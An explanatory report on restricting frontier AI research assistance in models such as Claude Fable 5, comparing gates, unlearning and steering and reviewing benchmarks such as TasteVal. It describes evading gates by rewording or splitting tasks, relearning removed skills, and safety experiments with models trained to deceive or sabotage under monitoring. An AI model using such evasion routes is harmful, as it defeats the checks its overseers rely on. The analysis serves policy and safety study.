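# Can frontier AI research assistance be removed from a model without harming its general coding?

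## What would have to go and what would have to stay

Large language models are programs that learn to continue text by training on very large collections of writing and code. Their developers then train them further to follow instructions. Programming is one of the things they do best, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use their models to build the next ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

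Some developers and policymakers would like a model that still does general coding but no longer helps with frontier AI research. AI research assistance is a model's help in designing, training, evaluating or speeding up AI models, and it counts as frontier assistance when it advances the most capable models rather than small or applied ones. General coding is ordinary software work, including the use of existing machine-learning libraries in products and in science. Anthropic attempted roughly this separation in June 2026, when it restricted "frontier LLM development" in its model Claude Fable 5.

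### What AI research consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which researchers come up with ideas and rank them, design experiments, run them and analyse the results. It counts writing and debugging code and collecting datasets as part of designing an experiment. The research group Epoch AI wanted a finer breakdown, because the standard American database of occupations describes computer scientists' work in phrases broad enough to fit almost any technical job. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, which a summary by Envisioning gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run", for example, covers watching training runs and fixing them while they are in progress, keeping large clusters of machines working, and keeping the finished model available to customers.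 Any large web company has staff who do something close to the last two.

The same holds, to differing degrees, for most of the work.

| Part of the work | At a frontier AI developer | Overlap with everyday software work |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and priorities | Deciding which model design, training method or dataset to try next | Small: product teams mostly choose among existing methods |
| Experiment design | Choosing a comparison, a small-scale trial and a measure of success | Moderate: data scientists and laboratories do this daily |
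| Training code | Programs that feed data to a model and adjust it | Large: firms train search and recommendation models with the same libraries |
| Distributed infrastructure | Spreading one training run over many machines and recovering from failures | Moderate: cloud services run big clusters, though few devote one to a single training run |
| Chip-level code | Routines, often in Nvidia's CUDA system, that get more speed out of a processor | Moderate: graphics and scientific simulation need them too |
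| Data | Collecting, filtering and generating training material | Large: much of it is ordinary data engineering |
| Evaluation and analysis | Building tests, scoring models, charting results | Large: it draws on software testing and statistics |

The overlap also grows with time. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes a one-product travel company whose developer trained a custom reranker (a model that reorders search results) and now fine-tunes models like CLIP. CLIP links images and text, and it counted as frontier research five years earlier.

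The effect of a restriction depends on how researchers spend their time. Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They regarded hypotheses and planning as vital but fairly quick, while coding and debugging took up much of the time, even for senior people. Their estimates of how much time automation would save varied widely. If a model could carry out a well-defined experiment, such as replacing one component of a language model and measuring the effect, one researcher expected to hand over 60% of the working day, while another expected to save hours or days in a project of several months.

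Eight interviews from 2024 are limited evidence, but Anthropic reported a similar pattern from inside the company two years later. Claude could match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in its ability to choose what to work on. So models helped most readily with the part of AI research that most resembles ordinary programming. Anthropic also argues that breakthroughs arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, a model restricted from discussing research ideas would still speed up the field considerably by fixing training code.

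The judgement gap also appears to be narrowing. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and had models propose the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's proposal 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for that of April 2026. This sample favours the models, since their proposals won only about 20% of the time at moments when the human had chosen well. The trend still suggests that models are becoming able to assist with the most distinctive part of AI research, so a restriction would have to cover it.

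### Why restrict it, and why not

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 gives two reasons for the restriction. The company fears speeding up AI development as a whole, though it says it is uncertain how severe this risk is. It also fears helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Chan and colleagues describe the feedback loop behind the first fear, in which AI systems find software improvements that yield more capable systems, which then find further improvements, with many copies working in parallel around the clock. Laws, retraining programmes and public institutions do not speed up to match. Safety research may also lag, because safety is harder to measure than capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) adds that very fast automated research could upset the balance of power within and between nations, and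 could end in catastrophe if combined with dangerous goals in the AI systems themselves.

By Anthropic's own evidence, none of this had happened by June 2026, so the restriction was a precaution against it happening later. The System Card concludes that the unrestricted model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones, and reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. Chan and colleagues expect shortages of computing power to slow the loop.

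The worry about overall pace is hard to reconcile with a rule that restricts customers but leaves the developer's own staff with the full model. A counter-proposal on the programmer Simon Willison's blog is that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for its own frontier work, while everyone else should have access. Anthropic would presumably reply, as it does to proposals for stopping alone in general, that a unilateral pause does little more than change who the front-runner is. That objection has some force, but it leaves the second reason, about less careful developers, as the main justification for the rule.

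Critics trust the second reason least because it makes a company the judge of its competitors. Will Brown, who leads research at the start-up Prime Intellect, took the restriction to mean "We are the only ones who have to do AI research", as Futurism reported. Chan and colleagues worry that automation will concentrate control over AI in any case, since fewer human researchers will take part in the decisions. A model that assists only its owner's researchers would add to that concentration. The restriction also enforces a commercial clause along with a safety policy, because Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to develop competing models with Claude. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, noted that the company had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing days before it called for the option of a worldwide slowdown,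 and that sceptics read such warnings as business strategy. The danger can be real even if the company has a commercial motive, but that motive is a good reason to want someone other than the seller to decide what to restrict.

A broad restriction on AI research assistance would also slow down safety research. Researchers who study deception and failures in models also train and test models, using much the same code as other AI researchers.

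How strong the restriction has to be also depends on the reason for it. Making thousands of researchers a little less productive would do something to slow the whole field. But if the aim is to keep help from one well-funded developer with poor safeguards, the restriction has to do more than inconvenience honest customers, because that developer will spend money to get around it.

### Where a developer can intervene

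A developer can intervene at several stages, starting with the training data. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting the next piece of text or code. The developer could leave documents about training large models out of the data. The model would then never learn from them directly, though it might infer some of their content from related material.

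Unlearning changes a finished model's weights to remove a chosen body of knowledge or a skill. The procedure lowers the model's performance on one collection of examples, the forget set, while maintaining it on another, the retain set. Here, the forget set would include questions about dividing a training run among thousands of chips, and the retain set would include web applications, database queries, and scripts that call an existing library to sort images.

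A developer can also leave the knowledge in place and change the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning, a shorter period of additional training, can teach a model to refuse certain tasks or do them worse. A steering vector has a similar purpose but acts while the model is running. It is a direction that the developer adds to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Anthropic listed both techniques among the methods in its first design for Fable 5, in the passage that Willison (2026) quoted.

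The last place is outside the model. A gate is a classifier, usually a smaller model, that screens requests or answers and determines whether the full model may respond. When it flags a request, the system can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model as a fallback. In the revised arrangement for Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests in Anthropic's own apps, and a notice tells the user so. Programs that connect directly to the model receive a refusal with a stated category unless their developers have set up a fallback.

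Leaving data out of training and unlearning are attempts to remove an ability, while refusal training, steering and gates withhold assistance that the model may still be able to give. Fable 5 is a clear example of withholding, because it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a small number of vetted partners with relevant safeguards lifted. Anyone who steals those weights, or finds a wording that gets past the gate, has the whole ability. Gating offers hardly any protection if anyone can download the model's weights, because the person running the model can leave out the gate.

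Withholding still has practical advantages, because a developer can lift it for trusted users and correct it quickly. When the biology gate on Fable 5 triggered too often, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. If unlearning had damaged the model's knowledge of biology, fixing it would have required a new version of the model.

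### What kind of boundary

All these methods presuppose some boundary between frontier AI research assistance and general coding, and the word can mean different things.

A boundary is definable if people who knew all the facts about a piece of work would agree on which side it fell. A rule that covered every training run above a set amount of computing power would meet this test fairly well, though it may have other faults.

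A rule is observable if you can tell from a request, and the code and conversation around it, which side of the line the request falls on. The computing-power rule does badly here, because a programmer who pastes in forty lines and asks why two machines are waiting for each other has not indicated how many other machines there are, and may have no reason to.

Frontier AI research assistance and general coding are separable if the model stores them apart. They are entangled to the extent that they rely on the same knowledge or weights, so that removing one harms the other. To find the fault in those forty lines, a model uses its knowledge of Python and networking and its general debugging skill, none of which anyone wants to remove.

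A gate works only if the boundary between frontier AI research assistance and general coding can be defined and observed. It can work even if the two abilities are completely entangled, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Unlearning requires that the abilities be separable and that someone can write the forget set, but once it is done, no one has to read requests or guess at intentions. Filtering the training data also requires separability, as well as a way to recognise the relevant documents among billions of others. If the boundary can't be defined, every method suffers. The other problems affect only some methods, so evidence against unlearning is weak evidence against gates.

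### What would count as success

First, the model must get worse at the target ability on new tasks as well as on the examples in the forget set, since a model can fail on those examples and still have the skill. If classifiers instead send requests to a fallback model, the drop can be no larger than the gap in ability between the two models. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 where its classifiers trigger. Opus 4.8 is also strong at programming, so the drop may be small.

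Removing AI research assistance must leave the model's general coding ability intact. Results on the retain set can be misleading because it contains only what its makers thought to include, and the removal may damage programming skills that nobody measured.

The ability must also be hard to regain. After unlearning, a small amount of further training can bring the lost skill back, which is called relearning. Users can get around a gate by rewording the request or by task decomposition, which means dividing a project into smaller tasks that each look ordinary. A sensible test compares the cost of regaining access to the ability with the cost of getting the same help from human engineers or another developer's model.

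Finally, the restriction should rarely block legitimate users. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that a gate flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged requests that belong to the restricted category, and it can be low even when the false positive rate is small. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that its original restriction would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Suppose that exactly 0.03% of requests, or 300 in every million, were frontier AI research. A gate that caught all 300 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would stop 9,997 legitimate requests, so only about 3 in 100 flags would be correct. For at least half the flags to be correct, the gate could wrongly flag no more than about 3 in every 10,000 legitimate requests.

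## Task analysis: where AI research ends and ordinary software work begins

A programmer sends a model forty lines of Python and an error log, and asks why a training job has frozen. The code trains a neural network on four processors. Each processor holds a copy of the network, works through its own share of the data and computes gradients, the numbers that determine how far to adjust each weight. After every batch, the processors exchange their gradients and average them, which keeps the copies identical. No processor can continue until all four have joined the exchange. The data was divided into 1,001 batches. One processor received 251 and the others 250 each, so at step 251 it waited for three processors that had already finished. Adding one line that discards the odd batch fixes the problem.

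Suppose four customers send this request. A hospital is adapting a small language model to summarise discharge notes. A physics group is training a network to imitate a slow simulation of turbulent flow. A safety group is training a small model to deceive so that the group can study how to detect deception. A company is pretraining a language model that it hopes will be the best in the world.

Most people who favour a restriction would want the model to help the hospital, the physicists and the safety group, but not the company. The category can therefore be defined in this case, but only by facts outside the code.

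The code would sometimes show that a request came from a large AI developer. A training run on ten thousand processors has to split the network as well as the data across machines, and it suffers from faults that small jobs rarely have. But engineers at large developers also debug small jobs, and they often reduce a problem to a short example before asking about it.

### Four rules for drawing the line

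A provider could draw the line by topic, by computing power, by purpose or by who is asking.

| Rule | What it catches | What it misses | Information it needs | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Every request about training on several processors, so all four customers | Frontier work on other topics, such as cleaning data | The text of the request | Yes |
| Computing power | The company's main pretraining run | The company's small trials, and work that involves no training | The size of the whole run | Rarely, unless it also rents out the machines |
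| Purpose | The company, if it is candid | Anyone who lies, and results that later serve another purpose | What the customer will do with the result | Only the customer's word |
| Who asks | Everything the company sends under its own name, even payroll software | Contractors, resellers and staff with personal accounts | Verified identity and ownership | In part, from account and payment details |

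Anthropic's original description of its restricted category was close to a topic rule, since one of its examples was distributed training infrastructure. A rule based on a narrower topic, such as the training of language models, would allow the physicists' work but still restrict the hospital's and the safety group's.

Computing power clearly separates the extremes. By a common estimate, training a language model takes 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. If the hospital trains a model with a billion weights on 100 million tokens, it needs about 6 × 10^17 operations. If the company trains one with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens, it needs about 9 × 10^25, or 150 million times as many. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold between the two, 10^25 operations, to pick out general-purpose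 models for extra scrutiny.

Developers try out ideas on small models first, which makes a threshold on computing power hard to set. Training a trial model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, and the safety group's model could easily be the same size. Any threshold low enough to cover the trial would then cover the safety group too. The rule also has to specify whether the computing power someone else used to build a model counts toward the threshold for a customer who only adapts it.

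Even inside a frontier developer, it is hard to get information about how computing power is used. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how a company divides its computing power among research activities, but they list systems for classifying that use as something still to be developed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) mentions caps on computing power for capabilities research among recent proposals for slowing development. The paper favours a different condition, evidence that the responsible people understand what they are building. A cap could work for a developer that reports its own usage to an inspector, but not for a provider that sees only a request.

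A rule based on the purpose of the work fits the reasons for the restriction better than one based on topic or computing power. It is also the easiest to evade, because anyone can falsely claim that their work is for a hospital.

Anthropic's stated reasons for the limit mostly concern who is asking. Fortune reported that the company defended the revised limit by citing its ban on using Claude to create competing AI systems and its wish not to help foreign adversaries improve theirs. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of documentation for programmers, describes the category as requests that "could assist the development of competing AI models". Under that wording, Anthropic may use Claude to fix the stalled job but a rival may not. The page also warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the category, as one would expect if a company cares who is asking but has to judge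 mainly by the text of the request.

Of the four rules, the identity rule sorts the four customers best, provided that someone checks who they are. A provider can ask for documents, as banks do, and can vet research groups before giving them access. But nobody can build an identity rule into a model's weights, because the rule depends on who is asking and a forget set contains only questions and code. If unlearning removes the ability to repair the stalled job, both the hospital and the company lose it. Unlearning and filtering the training data can therefore follow only a topic rule, which catches all four customers. A gate can consider the rest of the conversation, and an account system can use identity.

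### A frontier that moves

"Frontier" refers to the most capable current models and the work of their makers, so what it covers changes even if nobody rewrites the rule. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 as one of the strongest language models of its day. It has 1.5 billion weights, about as many as the small model that the safety group trains in the example. The travel company that adapts CLIP is a similar case.

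Techniques spread because once a method works, someone puts it into a free library, and other programmers can use it without understanding the details. Exchanging gradients between processors used to require specialist code, but today a programmer can set it up in a few lines. A restriction on a technique therefore affects mostly frontier developers in the technique's first year and a growing number of ordinary firms after that.

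A fixed threshold for computing power goes out of date in two ways. More organisations cross it as processors become cheaper, and better training methods let a developer build an equally capable model while staying below it. Regulators can adjust the threshold, but the first change calls for raising it and the second for lowering it. A rule could instead refer to rank, for example by covering the five developers with the strongest models. That would not go out of date, but it would miss a newcomer until its model was finished.

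Secrecy also makes it hard to define which techniques count as frontier AI research. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR said that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence because it might help other companies develop similar techniques. If the most valuable methods are secret, outsiders can't include them in a definition, and a developer that published a precise list of restricted techniques would show its rivals which ones to investigate.

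Gates suit a moving research frontier better than unlearning does, because they are quick to revise. A forget set compiled this year would miss next year's methods, and the model would still lack this year's methods when ordinary programmers came to need them.

### Why safety research falls on both sides

Chan and colleagues count safety and security research as part of AI research and development, along with capabilities research. In one kind of experiment they describe, a red team trains a language model to pursue a hidden objective and a blue team tries to discover it. In another, testers fine-tune or instruct a model to sabotage research and measure how often a company's monitoring catches it. Both kinds of experiment need the software that capabilities researchers use to load data, adjust weights and score results.

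Results from safety research are also useful for building better models. A model that reliably follows its user's instructions is both safer and a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, came partly out of safety research and then became a standard step in building chatbots. A test of whether a model can carry out AI research helps developers detect danger and also gives them a score to improve.

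Some of the work can still be sorted by topic. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the automation of safety research separately from that of capability research, which is possible only if someone can tell the two apart. They suggest that two kinds of work may matter more to safety: interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A gate could exempt requests on those topics. The safety group could then get help analysing its deceptive model, but not fixing the stalled job that prevents it from training one.

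Exempting known safety groups would solve that problem for those groups, but it would do less for researchers who work independently or publish their models. The author of Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, for example, builds open models in the non-profit sector, says the aim is to help the transition to very powerful AI go well, and complained of no longer being able to trust the best model for that work. The topic rule catches this researcher, though a rule about computing power might not. The result under a purpose rule depends on whether one thinks open models make AI safer or spread dangerous abilities, which is fiercely disputed. An identity rule would require deciding whether a non-profit that gives models away is a competitor. Unlike in the hospital example, people who knew all the facts could still disagree about this case.

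### Definitions already in use

Several organisations have tried to define automated AI research, mostly to measure or govern it inside the companies that build AI. The broadest definition, from Chan and colleagues, mainly at the research organisation GovAI, counts any use of AI to do part of the research pipeline, from suggesting a hypothesis to replacing the entire team. Their pipeline covers developing and improving AI systems in general, so repairing the hospital's job and repairing the company's both count.

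Recursive self-improvement is a much narrower idea. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* (2026) that using AI tools for AI research isn't enough, because the classic definition requires that no humans be needed. None of the four requests meets this definition. The practice at OpenAI that an employee described in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) doesn't meet it either, because people still directed the experiments, even though AI systems had largely taken over the training of experimental models.

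Frontier AI research assistance lies somewhere between these definitions, and the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is trying to draw a workable line there. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a process in which an AI system improves its own architecture, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. The institute expects this to develop gradually, through better models and better tools for connecting them, and acknowledges that there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

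Looking at configurations makes sense for an inspector who can visit a laboratory and find out what its AI systems are allowed to change and who approves the changes. A model provider can't learn this from a request. The repair to a stalled training job is the same whether a person or another AI system asked for it, and whether or not the finished network will train its successor.

Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site whose title means "When AI begins to build itself", replaces the single line with five levels:

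1. Ordinary research assistance needs no extra limits.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and keep logs.
3. Systems that propose their own hypotheses and change their own structure need limits on resources and permissions, along with outside testing.
4. Systems that do most of the research need a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Complete recursive self-improvement may not go ahead without supervision, and every experiment needs international assessment.

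The article places today's systems below the top level. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, helped debug its own training, but OpenAI's staff still chose the goals, the architecture and the computing budget. Under this scheme, the repair belongs to the lowest level for all four customers, including the frontier company. The levels depend on how much of the work people have handed over to AI, so they aren't designed to restrict help for competitors. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, a forum post, divides the idea into an easy and a hard form, and a commenter objected that the two are really part of a continuum. The same objection applies to the five levels, though regulators often have to divide a continuum somewhere.

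A provider can see how open-ended an instruction is. A DeepLearning.AI article, *RSI Is the New AGI*, reports that Anthropic had a language model sort coding problems into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. Claude Code's success rate on the open-ended ones rose from under 20% in September 2025 to 76% in May 2026. Such sorting might help identify requests that hand over an entire research project, but it wouldn't pick out AI research by itself, because many ordinary software projects also start with unclear goals.

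Companies' own safety frameworks instead measure the effect on the pace of progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to reduce the risks before deploying a model that crosses the High threshold, and to have safeguards during development as well if the model crosses the Critical threshold. According to the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, one test for Critical in self-improvement is whether model generations arrive five times as fast for several months, while Anthropic used a twofold threshold. The post objects that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months". It proposes halting once an independent body finds that models can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months.

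METR's report on Anthropic shows how hard such thresholds are to apply. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anyone applying a twofold threshold would have to decide whether to count the whole acceleration or only the part due to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds that Anthropic has published figures on productivity and on its oversight of AI agents, but has not said what values would trigger limits.

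A company can use these tests to detect when its research as a whole has changed, but not whether a particular request contributed to the change, because the pace of research results from thousands of tasks combined.

### The case for a vague boundary

A restriction could still be workable despite these unclear cases, and a developer that waited for a perfect definition could restrict hardly anything. Law also depends on categories with unclear edges. In a well-known example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule forbids vehicles in a park. People can argue about whether it covers bicycles and roller skates, but it still keeps out cars. Anthropic's categories for cybersecurity and biology have unclear edges too, and its documentation attaches the same kind of warning to them as to AI research.

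For frontier AI research, the clear core would contain tasks that few people outside frontier developers ever need, and that usually reveal themselves in the request:

- planning a pretraining run for a general-purpose language model on thousands of processors, including how to divide the computing budget between a larger model and more text;
- diagnosing faults that arise only in runs of that size;
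- inventing architectures or training methods for large language models and measuring whether the gain persists as the models grow;
- designing processors specifically for training such models;
- leaving an AI agent to propose, run and judge experiments aimed at making a general-purpose model more capable.

The hospital and the physicists need none of these tasks. The safety group might occasionally need to study how a behaviour changes as models grow, so even the core would need some exemptions. Someone could disguise a request or split it into ordinary-looking pieces. But a customer who pastes in the configuration for a run on ten thousand processors has supplied most of the evidence a gate needs.

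It is less clear how much restricting the core would achieve. In Owen's interviews, AI researchers spent much of their time on coding and debugging, and most of that work lies outside the core. The frontier company could still get help with its stalled job, its data, its small trials and its charts. In biology, by contrast, a restriction can focus on a few dangerous procedures, and withholding those may stop a project that depends on them. AI research has few single steps of that kind, so the loss of programming help from restricting the core would do little to slow the field. The restriction is more likely to hinder the fully automated research loop, because an agent that carries out whole projects has to perform the core tasks as well as the ordinary ones.

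A judge deciding a case at the edge of a legal category can hear evidence about what happened and why, and the decision guides later cases, whereas a gate classifies a request almost at once from the text it receives. A gate also makes errors away from the edge. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and being passed to the weaker model, even though biology has a clearer core than AI research does. Anthropic soon fixed that error. For a vague category to work as it does in law, the hospital would need some way to show who it is and what it is training, and someone at the provider would have to check.

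## Benchmark comparisons: whether coding and AI research ability come apart

A model that coded very well but was very bad at AI research would show that the combination supporters of a restriction want is possible. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, are the natural place to look for one. If models that code better are always better at AI research too, a developer has some reason to expect trouble removing one ability while keeping the other.

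### Research tests that mostly reward programming

METR's RE-Bench (2024) has seven tasks, including making a chip-level routine run faster and fine-tuning a small language model to answer questions. Each task comes with a working but mediocre solution, which scores 0, and an expert's good solution scores 1. The best AI agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored about twice as high when both had 32 hours.

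OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) consists of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle. In each, an AI agent trains a model to make predictions and earns a medal if its entry would have placed high enough among the human entries. In OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), an agent must reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper with code it writes from scratch. The best agent at launch scored 21%.

All three benchmarks reward programming heavily, PaperBench perhaps most of all, because the paper to be replicated already supplies the idea. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* that such tests often require agents to write whole codebases and so measure software engineering instead of research skill. Supplying finished code also has a drawback, since agents given a complete program on MLGym-Bench, a similar suite, ended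 up adjusting its settings. When a test uses old competitions, a model may also have seen the winning solutions during training.

Goldie and colleagues built DiscoGen, a task generator that keeps most of a program fixed and has the agent invent chosen parts of the learning algorithm, such as the formula that measures how wrong an answer is. It then scores the new algorithm on datasets the agent has never seen. The algorithms often did worse on these than on the practice datasets. This kind of test is closer to research than the older ones, on which a model can hardly do well without programming well, so the older tests' design creates some correlation with coding scores.

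### Checkable work and judgement

In November 2026 METR updated its measurements of abilities that matter for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), leading models' time horizons doubled every four months on METR's original plot. The update adds tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

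Models did worse when success was a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the estimated agreement among humans was 77%. Guessing would give 50%, so Fable 5 was a little over a third of the way from chance to human agreement.

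These results may reflect a gap between checkable work and judgement, rather than the gap between coding and research that a restriction would need. METR's models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, which has nothing to do with training neural networks. Ordinary programming shows a gap in judgement too. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a test of senior-level software work, lists Fable 5.1 with a basic solve rate of 57.9% but a "tasteful" solve rate of only 34.7%. Coding and AI research both involve checkable work and judgement, so a developer that weakened a model's judgement to keep it out of research could also make it a worse software architect.

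### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. It began in May 2024 with a time of about 45 minutes, and contributors had cut that to under two minutes by April 2026. Some of the gains came from better learning algorithms and others from faster code, so the contest combines AI research and coding ability in roughly the way real pretraining research does.

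Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a version of the contest about improving the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the weights during training. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target. The starting optimizer takes 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600, so a model that reached 2,945 would close half the gap.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by best result | Length of run |
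|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 27% | 2.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

The first and fourth rows are directly relevant to the limit in Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests in its place. After one day, Fable 5 had closed about two and a half times as much of the gap as Opus 4.8. Passing this task to Opus 4.8 would therefore slow a researcher considerably, although Opus 4.8 still made real progress on its own.

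The models' ranking depends on how long they run. Sonnet 5 was ahead of Opus 4.8 after a day but well behind it at the end. Grok 4.6 finished behind the older Grok 4.5, but it ran for only 0.6 days, while Grok 4.5 ran for 2.7. The models also used different harnesses, the programs that let a model run commands and keep notes. Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap in one harness and 46% in another.

The same differences make it unreliable to compare each model's speedrun result with its score on a coding test. Snorkel AI ran Fable 5.1 at medium effort in a simple harness. Prime Intellect ran Fable 5 at high effort in Claude Code for more than a week. A gap between two such scores could come from the harness or the budget as easily as from the model.

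METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided some of these problems by randomly assigning participants to models. They had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The better model made a large difference even though participants could supply their own judgement. But speeding up a script is as much programming as research, so the pilot doesn't show which ability produced the gain.

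### TasteVal: holding the coding constant

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures research judgement separately from programming by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, reads the task, describes experiments in words and interprets the results, but can't write or run the code for them. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment on one Nvidia H100 GPU and reports back. The Researcher never sees the Coder's programs, and the Coder isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. Two other language models check the messages in each direction to keep the roles separate.

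The eight tasks are secret so that models can't train on them. They include selecting pretraining data, pretraining and fine-tuning language models, and making models resist hostile prompts. In one published example, which is not in the test, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The chosen text is used to train a small language model that should predict clean text well in all nine. The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu. In a sample exchange, the Researcher first gives every language an equal share with no filtering, as a baseline. The Coder writes the program that picks the documents, runs the training and reports the error for each language, and the Researcher then decides what to try next.

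Each run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same Coder and budget, and the best attempt became the baseline. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

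The main score is a compute multiplier. If the expert baseline needs 40 processor hours to reach a certain result and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03 and OpenAI's o1 scored 0.07. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, and the best model, Opus 5.5, scored 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 a run, against $9,123 for the experts. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, so their scores are based on the other seven.

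Every model used the same programmer, yet their results differed by a factor of about 85. So good code is not enough for good AI research, and the choice of experiments matters enormously. But the newer Researchers are also better programmers than the older ones, although the test didn't measure this, so we can't conclude that research judgement can vary freely while coding ability stays the same.

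Splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder might have held the models back, since the Researcher sends written instructions and can't look in the code for clues. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. Its multiplier was 0.80, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.84 it scored with a separate Coder, so the split made no detectable difference for this model.

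That result is a problem for a restriction that targets only research judgement. The human experts in TasteVal did their research by sending plans to a strong coding model. If a frontier developer's model lost all its research judgement but kept its full coding ability, the developer's staff could supply the plans in the same way.

Extra thinking may also make up for some missing judgement. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5 think at length between experiments, its estimated multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and the total cost rose by 53%. The interval for the multiplier's rise runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. A customer left with a slightly weaker model may be able to recover part of the difference by paying for more thinking.

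### How much research TasteVal captures

TasteVal measures how well a model chooses experiments for a given problem, but not how well it chooses a problem worth solving. Its tasks also have clear scores that are quick to compute, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts never tried the harder version, so their performance might have fallen just as much.

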